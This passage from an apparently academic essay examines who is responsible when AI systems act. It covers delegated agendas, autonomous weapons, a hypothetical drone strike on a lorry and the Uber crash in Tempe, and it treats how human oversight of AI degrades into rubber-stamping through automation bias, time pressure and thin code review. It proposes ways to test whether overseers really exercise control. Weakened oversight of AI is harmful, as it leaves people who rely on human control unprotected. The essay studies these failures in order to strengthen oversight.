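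Two objections remain even if everyone does their part. The first concerns moral luck. If two group leaders have identical agendas but only the first has students who ask for meetings at the last minute rather than planning ahead, only she will find that her agent has neglected anyone. Baum and colleagues reply that both leaders are answerable for what happens within their roles, whether or not the agenda suits the cases that arise. Luck may affect whether a leader can justify the result or needs an excuse, but it doesn't turn an unforeseeable gap into a fault. They admit that this redistributes luck without removing it. That seems correct, because only the first leader has a student asking her for an explanation, and accepting such risks is part of having the role.

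The other objection is that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. An organisation might produce them to satisfy a regulator without changing how its agents behave. Baum and colleagues reply that real agendas contain reasons, that real inspections look for patterns, and that people remain answerable however good their paperwork is. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion, claiming only that it becomes easier to recognise. An outsider could check by asking when an inspection last changed the agenda and what the agent did differently afterwards.

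### How specific the earlier choice must be

A person can be the author of an act without choosing every detail of it. On Bratman's account, plans are incomplete when people adopt them, and someone who decides to drive to the coast has not yet chosen her lanes. Delegation differs because the machine fills in the details, so it matters which details the person was content to leave open. The group leader does not care whether the agent sends a reply at 10:04 or 10:07, and the reply is still hers even though the agent chose the time. She does care which people she meets, so if her agenda contains nothing to guide that choice, she has left open something she would have wanted to decide.

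Four instructions to an autonomous weapon show how authorship becomes weaker as the instruction becomes vaguer:

1. "Destroy the tank at the north end of the bridge at noon."
2. "Destroy every armoured vehicle in D-14 before dawn."
3. "Destroy whatever the program classifies as hostile."
4. "Defend the region."

The commander who gives the first instruction destroys that tank just as he would by firing a gun at it. The commander who gives the second has no particular vehicle in mind, but he intends to destroy every one that fits the description, however many there are. Both instructions meet Peacocke's condition, because a different description would have led the weapon to different targets.

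Under the third instruction, his contribution depends on what he knows about the program. If he has studied how it classifies vehicles and agrees with the result, this is a shorter way of giving the second instruction. If he has no idea what it classifies as hostile, he intentionally relies on the program, and it selects targets by criteria he might reject. He is responsible for taking that risk, and on Davidson's rule he still destroys the vehicles, but the selection reflects almost none of his own judgement. Under the fourth instruction, he shares a goal with the weapon's designers and leaves nearly every decision to the machine.

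The commander carries out the attack by sending a particular weapon to a particular place, as well as by giving it precise criteria. Precise criteria alone would not be enough, since an engineer who wrote the same criteria into the weapon's software years earlier, without knowing who would use it or where, did not carry out the attack.

How precise an instruction must be therefore depends on what the person claims or denies as her own. The group leader's instruction to decline meetings when the calendar is full is specific enough to make each refusal hers, but it doesn't make the neglect of her students intentional, because she didn't have that pattern in mind and hadn't agreed to it. If she then reads the week's record, sees what has happened to the students and leaves the agenda as it is, then even though she writes none of the refusals herself, she will be knowingly neglecting them the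 following week.

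## Whether people and machines can share agency

The commander and the group leader each delegate to a machine more or less alone. Many acts involve more people, none of whom does everything the act requires. In a hypothetical air strike, contractors label aerial photographs, following a written rule that any lorry with a canvas cover is military. Engineers train a program on the labels. Two years later, the program nominates a canvas-covered lorry on a mountain road as a target. An analyst watches a minute of video and confirms the nomination, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires a missile from a drone. The missile kills all the fruit pickers the lorry was taking home.

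There are four common models of how people and machines act together, and they differ about whose act the strike was:

| Model | The program's part | Whose act the strike is |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | An instrument, like a pair of binoculars | The people who used it |
| Delegate | A subordinate that works on orders and under supervision | The people who gave the orders |
| Partner | A participant that shares the crew's aim | The crew's and the program's together |
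| Network | One of many elements that produce the strike between them | The whole network's |

### Tools that can act

Köhler (2020) argues in *Instrumental Robots* that a machine can act by itself and still be a tool, because whether something is a tool depends on how people use it, not on how clever it is. He accepts that many machines are agents in a thin sense, because they represent their surroundings, have goals, and intervene when the two don't match. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably qualifies. But a police dog is an agent too, and its handler still uses it as an instrument.

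The comparison with dogs also suggests who is responsible when something goes wrong. Trainers have to prepare a dog for its job, make sure its handler can control it, and warn the handler of the risks. The handler has to protect bystanders. Köhler would hold the makers and users of AI to similar but stricter duties, because they have more control over a machine than anyone has over a dog. If everyone took due care and the risk was small, he would call a death an accident for which nobody is responsible.

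On the tool model, the crew attacked the lorry, and the contractors and engineers supplied a defective instrument, like a factory that makes rifles with crooked sights. The model fits the missile better than it fits the program that nominated the target. A rifleman usually has a target in mind before he raises his rifle, whereas the analyst had no interest in this lorry until the program picked it out. Binoculars can also show a soldier a lorry he wasn't looking for, but they don't classify it as military. The tool model may be right about who carried out the strike, but it doesn't explain how the crew came to want to attack the lorry.

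### Delegates under command

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives machines a larger part. He distinguishes four kinds of agency, each of which may be limited to one area of activity:

- **Basic agency** is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings. A robot has it if it searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- **Principled agency** is pursuing a goal within rules, as a footballer does.
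- **Supervised and deferential agency** is doing this under an authority who can intervene or take over.
- **Responsible agency** includes the ability to understand criticism, and to defend what one did or change it.

A self-driving car has the first three kinds of agency but not responsible agency. Much the same is true of a small child, though she can do many more things.

Nyholm then considers who started the activity. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own, because the game was her idea. If a parent tells her to rake leaves and supervises her, the two are collaborating, even if the child does most of the work. Cars don't decide to go shopping and military robots don't choose the aims of a war, so their agency is collaborative too. In another case, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the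 work, but the adult is responsible. For the same reason, he thinks the people who initiate, supervise and manage a machine are responsible for what it does.

The delegate model explains how one person can be the author of something another agent did. A woman whose estate agent sells her house on her instructions has sold it, even if she never meets the buyer. Similarly, the commander can count the nomination as his own if the lorry fitted what he had told the program to look for. If he had asked only for tanks, the nomination wasn't his, and his part began when he accepted it. A human delegate might have questioned the rule about canvas covers. The program lacks responsible agency, so somebody else had to question the rule.

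To find out who that is, Nyholm suggests five questions. Applied to the strike, they give several answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who supervises the program? | The commander |
| Who can start, take over or stop the attack? | The commander and the operator |
| Whose preferences does the program follow? | The commander's, and those of whoever wrote the labelling rule |
| Who is best placed to observe what it does? | The analyst |
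| Who understands, at least in outline, how it works? | The engineers |

de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that the questions can point to different people in this way. The problem is worse if those people aren't working together. The owner of a self-driving car may choose to go to the grocery shop while the manufacturer's software determines how the car gets there. Each collaborates with the car, but they don't collaborate with each other. Manufacturers have also taken different positions on their own share. After one of its cars hit a bus in February 2016, Google said that it bore "some responsibility". After the fatal crash that May, Tesla said that its customer was "always in control and responsible".

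de Jong concludes that responsibility gaps can remain even when we know everyone who was involved, because the blame may not add up to what the harm seems to deserve. As Baum and colleagues argue, though, one person's responsibility does not reduce another's, so blame is not a fixed amount to divide. de Jong is on firmer ground about the practical difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. When several companies wrote parts of the software, it may be impossible to establish who did what.

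### Whether a machine can be a partner

Nyholm describes his hierarchical arrangement as collaboration. Köhler thinks this description is too strong. Two friends who go for a walk together have a shared intention, while two strangers who happen to walk side by side do not. Philosophers disagree about what a shared intention involves.

For Margaret Gilbert, people who share an intention are committed to one another, so only beings that can have obligations can share one. John Searle thinks each person needs an intention of the form "we intend to walk", which he regards as a basic biological capacity. Both views exclude present machines. Michael Bratman's account is less demanding. Anna and Ben intend to walk together if:

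1. Anna intends that they walk, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and by way of detailed plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Scott Shapiro extended this account to groups with a chain of command, in which subordinates intend to fit their plans to the orders they receive.

Köhler argues that a driver and a self-driving car need not meet even the first condition. The driver intends to use the car to get home, and the car, if it intends anything, intends to reach an address. Neither has to intend that they drive home together. Supervision is therefore not enough for joint action, even within a chain of command. Köhler would say that the adult in the bank robbery uses the child as an instrument. The program that nominated the lorry is even less like a partner, since it would have classified the lorry the same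 way if nobody had planned an attack.

Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, also doubts that machines can act jointly. (He is not the Miller who wrote about Barry and the skyscraper.) He defines a joint action as one in which each person intentionally does her part, correctly believing that together they will achieve an end that each has only because the others have it too. In his example, an analyst judges whether a man is planting a bomb, and an operator fires if she says he is. The operator won't fire without her report, and she wouldn't make the report unless she expected the operator to act on it. If robots did both jobs, the dependence would run only one way, because the first robot could identify the man whether or not the second fired. And if each robot waited for the other to act first, neither would act.

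These arguments seem to depend on how engineers set up the robots. Engineers could make the first robot start work only when the second was ready to fire, and they could avoid the deadlock by having each robot signal that it was ready before either acted. Miller's better argument is that machines have no ends of their own to share. He argues that they cannot value anything for its own sake and that they lack the beliefs, desires and emotions to which intentions are closely connected.

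Functionalists deny that intentions require anything so rich. They identify a mental state by what it does, so any state that functions as an intention is an intention, whatever the system is made of. Suppose an AI agent helps someone write a grant application. It keeps track of what they are both trying to do, changes its plan when she changes hers, and reminds her of a form she has forgotten. She corrects its mistakes. They seem to come close to meeting Bratman's conditions. Köhler accepts that Bratman's account allows this in principle, but he thinks most machines of the present and near future are unlikely to have the abilities that acting together requires, because they can do their jobs without those abilities.

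A sceptic could reply that the agent would help just as readily if she decided to sabotage the application. It would then be following her, whereas a human colleague who shared her aim would object. Engineers could make the agent object too, but the sceptic would probably say that it still didn't care about the grant. The two sides disagree about whether sharing an aim requires caring about it, and better coordination by machines won't settle that.

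Whether people and machines can share agency matters less for responsibility than one might expect. Even if the program that proposed the lorry as a target shared the crew's aim, it could not justify itself to the victims' families, and the crew would be just as responsible. Similarly, the adult in the bank robbery is no less responsible if the child was a willing partner.

### Joint responsibility among the people

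Miller thinks that collective responsibility can fill many supposed gaps, but he means the responsibility of people. In his view, a group has no responsibility beyond that of its members, each of whom is responsible for her own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the result.

In Miller's fuller version of the drone example, a soldier on the ground reports a man digging, analysts study close-up video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. The soldier and the analysts contribute what he calls epistemic actions, which aim at knowledge, while firing is a kinetic action. All of them are jointly morally responsible for killing the man, although under their organisation's rules the commander alone may have to answer for it.

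By this account, the analyst, the commander and the operator jointly attacked the lorry. On Davidson's rule about descriptions, they also killed the fruit pickers, though not intentionally. If the contractors thought they were labelling photographs for a traffic survey, they took no part in the attack, because they didn't believe they were helping to attack anything. The engineers knew the program was for finding targets, but they had never heard of this lorry. Miller says that designers and manufacturers who know a weapon is unpredictable share responsibility for the harm it does. His definition of joint action doesn't clearly include them, since the strike was not their shared end. It would be easier to say that building and introducing the weapon was an earlier joint action, which made the strike possible.

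What people are jointly responsible for also depends on how much they can judge in the time they have. Miller describes three versions of a weapon that attacks unless someone overrides it. In the first, the staff have enough time and information to judge each target, so they can be responsible for every attack they allow. In the second, too many aircraft approach at once for anyone to judge each one, but someone can still decide whether the weapon should start or stop firing. In the third, a single attacker approaches with civilians nearby, and nobody has time to make an informed judgement. Responsibility then falls on the commanders who jointly decided to use the weapon there.

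### Agency in a network

The first three models treat people and machines as separate agents and ask how they are related. The French sociologist Bruno Latour (1994), in *On Technical Mediation*, wanted to escape this division between humans and things. *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a later version of the argument, gives the example of an angry man who picks up a gun. The man and the gun form a new agent, which may have a new goal. He may have wanted only to hurt his enemy, but with the gun in his hand he wants to kill him. Latour therefore rejects both the American slogan "Guns kill people," which makes the gun seem to be in charge, and the slogan "People kill people," which makes it a neutral tool.

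Latour calls anything that takes part in an action an actant, human or not, and holds that the action belongs to all the actants together. This approach became known as actor-network theory. He writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies", because flying needs airports as well as aircraft. Kropp and Renner take a similar view of automated healthcare, where a robot can act only together with the people who deploy and maintain it, and their work depends on the robot.

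The network model explains the nomination better than the tool model. The analyst's intention to attack the lorry came from working with the program, and she had no earlier plan that it could help carry out.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, applies the network model to armed forces. She prefers the term "human agency" to "human control". Debates about control began with the final stage of an attack, when someone approves it or fires, which drew attention away from earlier work such as preparing data. "Control" also suggests that influence runs only from people to machines, whereas software now performs part of the reasoning that leads to a decision. Bode finds this one-way view in British and American military documents, which treat AI as a tool that makes up for human weaknesses. She objects that giving a task to a machine also creates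 new weaknesses, for example because people are bad at staying alert when they only have to watch.

Bode sees agency as distributed, located in the relations between people and machines and in what they do together. She places five example practices on a spectrum from human agency to machine agency. Practices nearer the human end leave more room for human judgement. The lorry strike would be near the human end if the analyst had an afternoon to study the road and could propose targets herself, and near the machine end if the program sent her a new nomination every 20 seconds.

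Time pressure, large amounts of data and automation bias all push practices towards the machine end of the line. A crew's position on the line can also shift as its habits change, even if nobody alters the equipment. Bode therefore wants armed forces to map their practices and decide which of them are acceptable. She suggests that machine agency may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets.

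The line is useful for comparing two ways of working with the same program, but it can't show whose agency has grown. Bode points out that machine agency is never separate from people, because people designed the software and labelled its data. So when the analyst loses influence, some of it may pass to other people. Whoever wrote the rule about canvas covers had more influence over this lorry's fate than the analyst did, but that influence would appear on the line as the machine's.

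### Explaining the strike and answering for it

If agency belongs to the network, there may be nobody to hold responsible for what it does. Each person can say they played only a small part and blame someone else. Latour writes that "Responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants", but a missile cannot be held responsible. International law is addressed to people, and Bode thinks distributed agency adds to existing worries about responsibility gaps. She also warns of the opposite outcome, in which one person takes the blame for a process they barely influenced. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

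We can avoid the first danger by separating what caused the strike from who must answer for it. An investigator might attribute a plane crash to a cracked bolt, a tired mechanic and a rushed timetable, but the bolt cannot answer for the crash. Miller likewise holds that volcanoes and robots can be causally responsible for a death, but only people can be morally responsible, or responsible because of their jobs. If Latour is describing causes, the missile does have a share in causing the strike, and this doesn't reduce the crew's duty to answer for it. His own example also leaves room for individuals. The Air Force flies, but a particular pilot still flew this aircraft this morning, and her superiors can ask why she flew so low.

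An explanation can still affect who must answer, and for what. If the analyst had only a minute of blurred video, she has an excuse, and the inquiry should ask who decided that a minute was enough. If investigators trace the mistake to the labels, they will want to question whoever wrote the rule. With a good account of the network, they can find people they would have missed by studying only the final approval.

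In 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) summarises the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The software detected the woman six seconds before impact but repeatedly changed how it classified her. It was designed to leave emergency braking to a safety driver, who was not paying enough attention.

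For Parks, accountability means being able to justify one's actions to the people they affect. He sees the crash as a case of many hands, and concludes that no party was in a position to recognise what the pedestrian needed and respond competently. This seems hasty, because the safety driver was there to do that, and people at the company had decided to rely on her for emergency braking. She can be asked why she wasn't watching the road, and they can be asked why they thought one person's attention was enough. Both questions need answers because they concern different choices.

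The distinction doesn't guarantee that someone was at fault. Miller suggests that institutions can create responsibilities in advance by changing people's jobs. For example, an air force could make one officer responsible for checking the labelling rules before anyone uses the program.

John Danaher raises three objections to the related idea of holding commanders responsible for whatever their machines do. According to de Jong, these are that the punishment may seem out of proportion to the commander's fault, that the rule may discourage useful inventions, and that it is hard to apply to scattered organisations with no clear hierarchy. The first is less serious if the officer has to explain the labelling rules and is punished only for failing in her duty to check them. The third is harder to avoid, because the company that labelled the photographs may have closed by the time of the strike.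 The air force would therefore have to obtain the rules when it bought the program and make sure the officer understood them. The fruit pickers' families could then ask her why a canvas cover was enough for a lorry to be labelled military, even though she would not be the author of the strike.

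## Telling human control from human presence

An air force can make an officer responsible for its labelling rules, but if she signs whatever the contractors send her, the program will nominate the same lorries as before. Her record will look the same as that of a colleague who studies every rule and hasn't yet found one to reject. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have proposed several ways to tell such people apart. Most are based on the conditions a person works under, such as how much time and information she has, and a few are based on what she does.

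### Why a place in the loop is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven identify three ideas behind the demand for meaningful human control. One is that a person can be in the loop without being in control. She may lack information or options, like someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts her. Or she may influence only the less morally important parts of the process.

A large contribution may not be enough for control either. A commander who picks every target himself affects what a weapon does, but he lacks control if he overestimates the weapon or is too exhausted to respond properly to what he sees.

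Some forms of civil liability require little more than a causal connection between a person and a harm. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and a government can't give someone these by adding their name to a procedure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding that person responsible may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

These ideas rule out the console with a disconnected reject button and the one whose operator presses as soon as a green light comes on. They are less help with the original console, whose operator has some information and some time, because they don't specify how much of either would be enough. The tracking condition doesn't specify this either, because a console can track the commander's reasons while its operator contributes nothing.

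### Signs of a rubber stamp

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system "quasi-automated" if the people in it only rubber-stamp what a machine has decided. He worries that companies have a legal motive to build such systems. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, and a company might avoid the restriction by employing someone to approve the machine's decisions.

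Most of Wagner's examples involve people who have little time to act. Drivers of partly automated cars need around 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately again, so they can do little in a sudden emergency. A border guard in the European Union has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Police officers at some borders receive a program's suggestions about which passengers to search. In theory they can ignore the suggestions, but Wagner thinks they hardly ever do, partly because the police use the searches to find out how well the program works. Facebook's content moderators had a few seconds for each item, and another algorithm then checked their decisions for consistency.

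He proposes seven criteria, which apply to the console operator as follows:

| Criterion | What suggests quasi-automation | The console operator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Very little for each decision | Has eight seconds |
| Qualification | Little training for the task | Is trained |
| Liability | Heavy legal liability if the system fails | May face trial if the aircraft is an airliner |
| Support | Little help with stressful work | Depends on her unit |
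| Adaptation | The person must fit in with the machine | Works to the machine's countdown |
| Information | Relevant facts are missing | Sees a label and a score without the evidence |
| Agency | No authority to disagree, or hardly any disagreement | Has a working reject button, which she may never use |

Liability doesn't belong with the other criteria, because it concerns what will happen to the operator rather than what she can do. An airline captain, for example, has both heavy liability and a great deal of control. Heavy liability is a bad sign only when the other criteria suggest that the operator could have done little, in which case she may be there so that someone can be held liable.

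The criteria work well for the moderators, who do badly on nearly all of them. They work less well for a highly qualified analyst who has an hour for each case and always defers to the machine. Only the last criterion would catch her. Wagner considers it highly likely that a person who very rarely disagrees with the machine has too little agency, but a careful operator may also very rarely disagree if the machine makes only one mistake in 1,000.

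### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin with the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has four things:

- causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about her situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
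- self-control, meaning that she can decide on a course of action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce risks and gives other people's interests due weight.

How much of each she needs depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions committee may need only the freedom to ignore a program's ranking. A stop button that doesn't work is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". She can lose self-control through illness or lack of sleep, or because the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

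Sterz and colleagues illustrate the fourth condition, fitting intentions, with a racist who oversees a university admissions program and overrules it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, but his oversight is ineffective because he uses it to do harm. He still fully controls what he does to the rankings, and each change is his own act. A test for control should therefore leave out the fourth condition. This is consistent with the paper, which equates the first three conditions with moral responsibility and adds fitting intentions only for effective oversight.

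Sterz and colleagues describe self-control as guidance control, but their account is stricter because it also requires that the person can decide on any course of action open to her. On the natural reading of this requirement, Jones in Frankfurt's example fails it even though he has guidance control, because Black would stop him from deciding otherwise. The requirement suits an overseer, whose job is to stop things, better than it suits responsibility in general.

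The conditions also help identify what is going wrong. Training with simulated errors can help an operator recognise real ones. Designers can withhold the machine's answer until she has formed her own view, so that it doesn't influence her. Having to explain her decisions may make her more attentive. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the machine, she may let a bad recommendation through because she can't think how to justify rejecting it. Her other duties can also interfere with oversight. A manager who has to recruit the best candidates and also check the recruitment software for unfairness may find that the only way to correct unfairness is to interview people who look weaker.

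*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends this approach to designing the overseer's job. Designers can make the work motivating enough that good intentions are more likely to last, though they can't prevent people with bad intentions from becoming overseers.

Unlike Wagner's last criterion, the four conditions don't count against someone who seldom disagrees with an excellent machine. However, they describe only what a person is able to do. An inspector could confirm that the console operator has a working button, adequate training and a clear screen, and still not know whether she reads the screen.

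### Three jobs for the human

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini start from the main objections to weapons without human control and work out what people must contribute to a weapon's use. They conclude that human control is meaningful only if people fill three roles.

A "fail-safe actor" stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians. People suit this role because they and machines make different kinds of mistakes. Researchers have fooled image-recognition programs into classifying a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle, mistakes no soldier would make. An "accountability attractor" is someone who meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. A "moral agency enactor" ensures that a moral agent, rather than an artefact, makes the decisions that affect people's lives,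 bodies and property.

Checking for each role reveals a defect that checking for the others would miss. If a state promises to compensate every victim but no individual could ever stand trial, nobody serves as an accountability attractor. If a machine classifies targets more accurately than any soldier but attacks people without a human decision, nobody serves as a moral agency enactor, the role that the man holding up his trousers needed somebody to fill.

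Amoroso and Tamburrini think different weapons need different levels of human control. By default, they would have a person choose the targets, perhaps from a list that a program suggests. States could agree on exceptions based on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, a human veto might be enough for a system that only shoots down incoming shells, and human approval of a program's choice might be enough in a desert without civilians. The console gives its operator eight seconds to approve an attack, possibly on an aircraft with people aboard. That falls below their default, so it would need an agreed exception.

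Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach is better at showing which roles need filling than at showing whether anyone fills them. A ministry could write all three roles into an operator's job description. She would then be the person to prosecute after a mistake, even if the console gave her no realistic way of preventing it. Amoroso and Tamburrini can reply that she doesn't meet the conditions for criminal responsibility and so fills none of the roles. They would be right, but showing this requires finding out what difference she makes to the outcome.

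### What an approval rate cannot show

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An operator can approve or override each one. Overriding a wrong recommendation leads to a good outcome, and overriding a right one leads to a bad outcome. Three operators each handle all 1,000. Operator A approves them all. Operator B overrides 40 of the wrong ones and 19 of the right ones. Operator C overrides 59 at random without reading them, and about 3 of those 59 recommendations will be wrong.

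| Operator | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Approval rate | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 950 (0%) | 100% | 950 |
| B | 40 of 50 (80%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 94.1% | 971 |
| C | about 3 of 50 (6%) | about 56 of 950 (6%) | 94.1% | about 897 |

B and C have the same approval rate, so that rate can't show which of them is in control. Wagner's last criterion would rate B and C equally and C above A, though C does the most damage. If a regulator judged operators by how often they disagreed with the machine, A could improve her record by rejecting a few recommendations without looking at them.

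The difference between the two override rates is more informative. B is 78 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when it is wrong than when it is right. For A and C the difference is zero, because their decisions don't depend on whether the machine is right. This measures responsiveness from the outside, by comparing what an operator did in cases where the facts differed rather than imagining what she would have done.

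A large difference between the two rates does not guarantee better results. Suppose a fourth operator, D, overrides 40 wrong recommendations and 57 right ones. Her rates are 80 and 6 per cent, so she clearly distinguishes between them, but she achieves 933 good outcomes, 17 fewer than A. There are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so overriding helps only if an operator's rate for the wrong ones is more than 19 times her rate for the right ones. B's ratio is 40, and D's is about 13. D has more control than A but gets worse results, and an employer who cared only about the total might reasonably replace her with a machine that nobody checks.

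The measure also has to allow for chance. Someone who wanted to cause harm might recognise every wrong recommendation, approve it, and override 59 right ones. Her override rate would be 0 per cent for the wrong ones and 6 per cent for the right ones. This negative difference would suggest that, like the racist, she had control and used it with bad intentions. But an operator who overrode 59 recommendations at random would miss every wrong one about 4 per cent of the time, so one such run is weak evidence of sabotage.

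A zero difference doesn't show whether the operator or the console is at fault. If the 50 mistakes come from relying on one radar station, and the screen shows nothing about that station, no operator, however attentive, could tell them apart from the rest. Her employer could check by giving the same screens to rested experts with unlimited time. If the experts do no better, the console is at fault. A large difference can also mislead. If B used a second program to decide which recommendations to override, her figures would be just as good, but they would measure that program's accuracy instead of her own judgement.

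The hardest part in practice is finding out which recommendations were wrong. A mistaken approval becomes known when an airliner is destroyed, but if the operator rejects a recommendation, the aircraft may fly away without anyone learning what it was. Airports solve a similar problem by adding artificial images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices them. A console could insert fake aircraft tracks in the same way, provided that approving one couldn't launch a missile.

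### Automation bias, vigilance and time pressure

Operators tend to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, which psychologists call automation bias. This leads them to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine didn't report. The bias grows with good experience of a system. If it has worked well for months, it is sensible for operators to attend to something else, and if nothing bad happens, they learn to be careless.

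In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, both the least and the most experienced groups reached the correct assessment about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20 per cent for the least experienced and 45 per cent for the most experienced. Experience therefore mainly affected how often they resisted bad advice, an effect that an overall rate of agreement would mostly have hidden.

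Training in AI doesn't remove the bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. They randomly assigned the doctors to two groups and put deliberate errors into one group's advice on three cases. That group averaged 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. Since both groups had advice, the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the experiment can't show how the doctors would have done alone.

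Rosbach and colleagues (2025) tested whether time pressure makes the bias worse. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The advice improved their overall performance, but in 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did seem to make them more serious, because the specialists relied more heavily on the bad advice. With so few participants, the finding about time is tentative. Even the hurried specialists had also formed their own view before they saw the AI's, whereas the console operator sees the label "hostile" first.

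Another problem is that people who watch for rare events often miss them. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Mackworth was studying the work of radar operators, who had little to do except watch. Designers who automate most of a task and leave a person to monitor the rest give that person the same kind of work, even if they also provide a working stop button.

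### Reviewing code that a machine wrote

Software companies normally require a second person to approve a change to their code, and they keep records of who did so. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to follow 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The study covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked everyone to double their output using AI.

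By the end, AI tools were writing about 90 per cent of these changes. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Three things happened to human review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
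| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and to have met the extra demand by simply approving more.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. A reviewer may read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, so neither a silent approval nor a high approval rate proves neglect. The share of changes the company reversed also did not rise, and developers were not especially likely to submit a bug fix after an AI-written change. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss faults that take longer to appear. The study has no control group of companies, and this company was unusually enthusiastic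 about AI. To learn whether its reviewers still exercised control, someone would have to submit code with known faults and see how many the reviewers caught.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests submitted by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, and they attracted about 9 per cent more comments. So review became thinner because there was more work of all kinds to review, not simply because reviewers were approving AI's work without checking it.

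*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar comparison for public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically lower for changes with such signs, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people may account for it.

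### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, people often blame the person closest to it. If she had little control over what went wrong, she becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and by taking the blame she protects the system and the organisation behind it.

The Uber crash in Tempe shows how this can happen and how hard it can be to judge. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report (2019), before the safety driver got into the car, the company's engineers had set the manufacturer's emergency braking to switch off whenever their software was driving. They had also programmed the software to wait one second before responding to an emergency, so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before impact. A few months before the crash, the company had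 reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It had cameras that could show whether drivers were watching the road, but it rarely checked the recordings.

The driver was looking at her phone for much of the journey. The safety board found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road, and that the company's poor safety culture contributed. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The following year the driver was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

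If her job had begun only with the warning, this would be a pure case of a moral crumple zone. Nobody can do anything useful in 0.2 seconds, and Wagner's figures suggest that a driver needs about 50 times as long. But her job was to watch the road throughout, and the police concluded that she could have avoided the crash if she had done so. She had causal power, and she would have had the necessary knowledge if she had looked up. It is less clear how much self-control she had, in Sterz and colleagues' sense. Looking at a phone is a choice, but Mackworth's experiments suggest that even people who try to keep watching a machine will start to miss things if they have to act only once in many hours.

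So the driver was at fault and deserved blame. But the blame was distributed unjustly, since the people who removed her colleague and delayed the brakes had plenty of time to think about their decisions. Punishing her also does little to prevent another crash if the next driver has the same job. Wagner recommends following European aviation law, which protects front-line staff from punishment for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. The driver might not have qualified for this protection, but investigators would still have had to examine the arrangements that made her failure likely.

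People who have no real choice seem to recognise this about themselves. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

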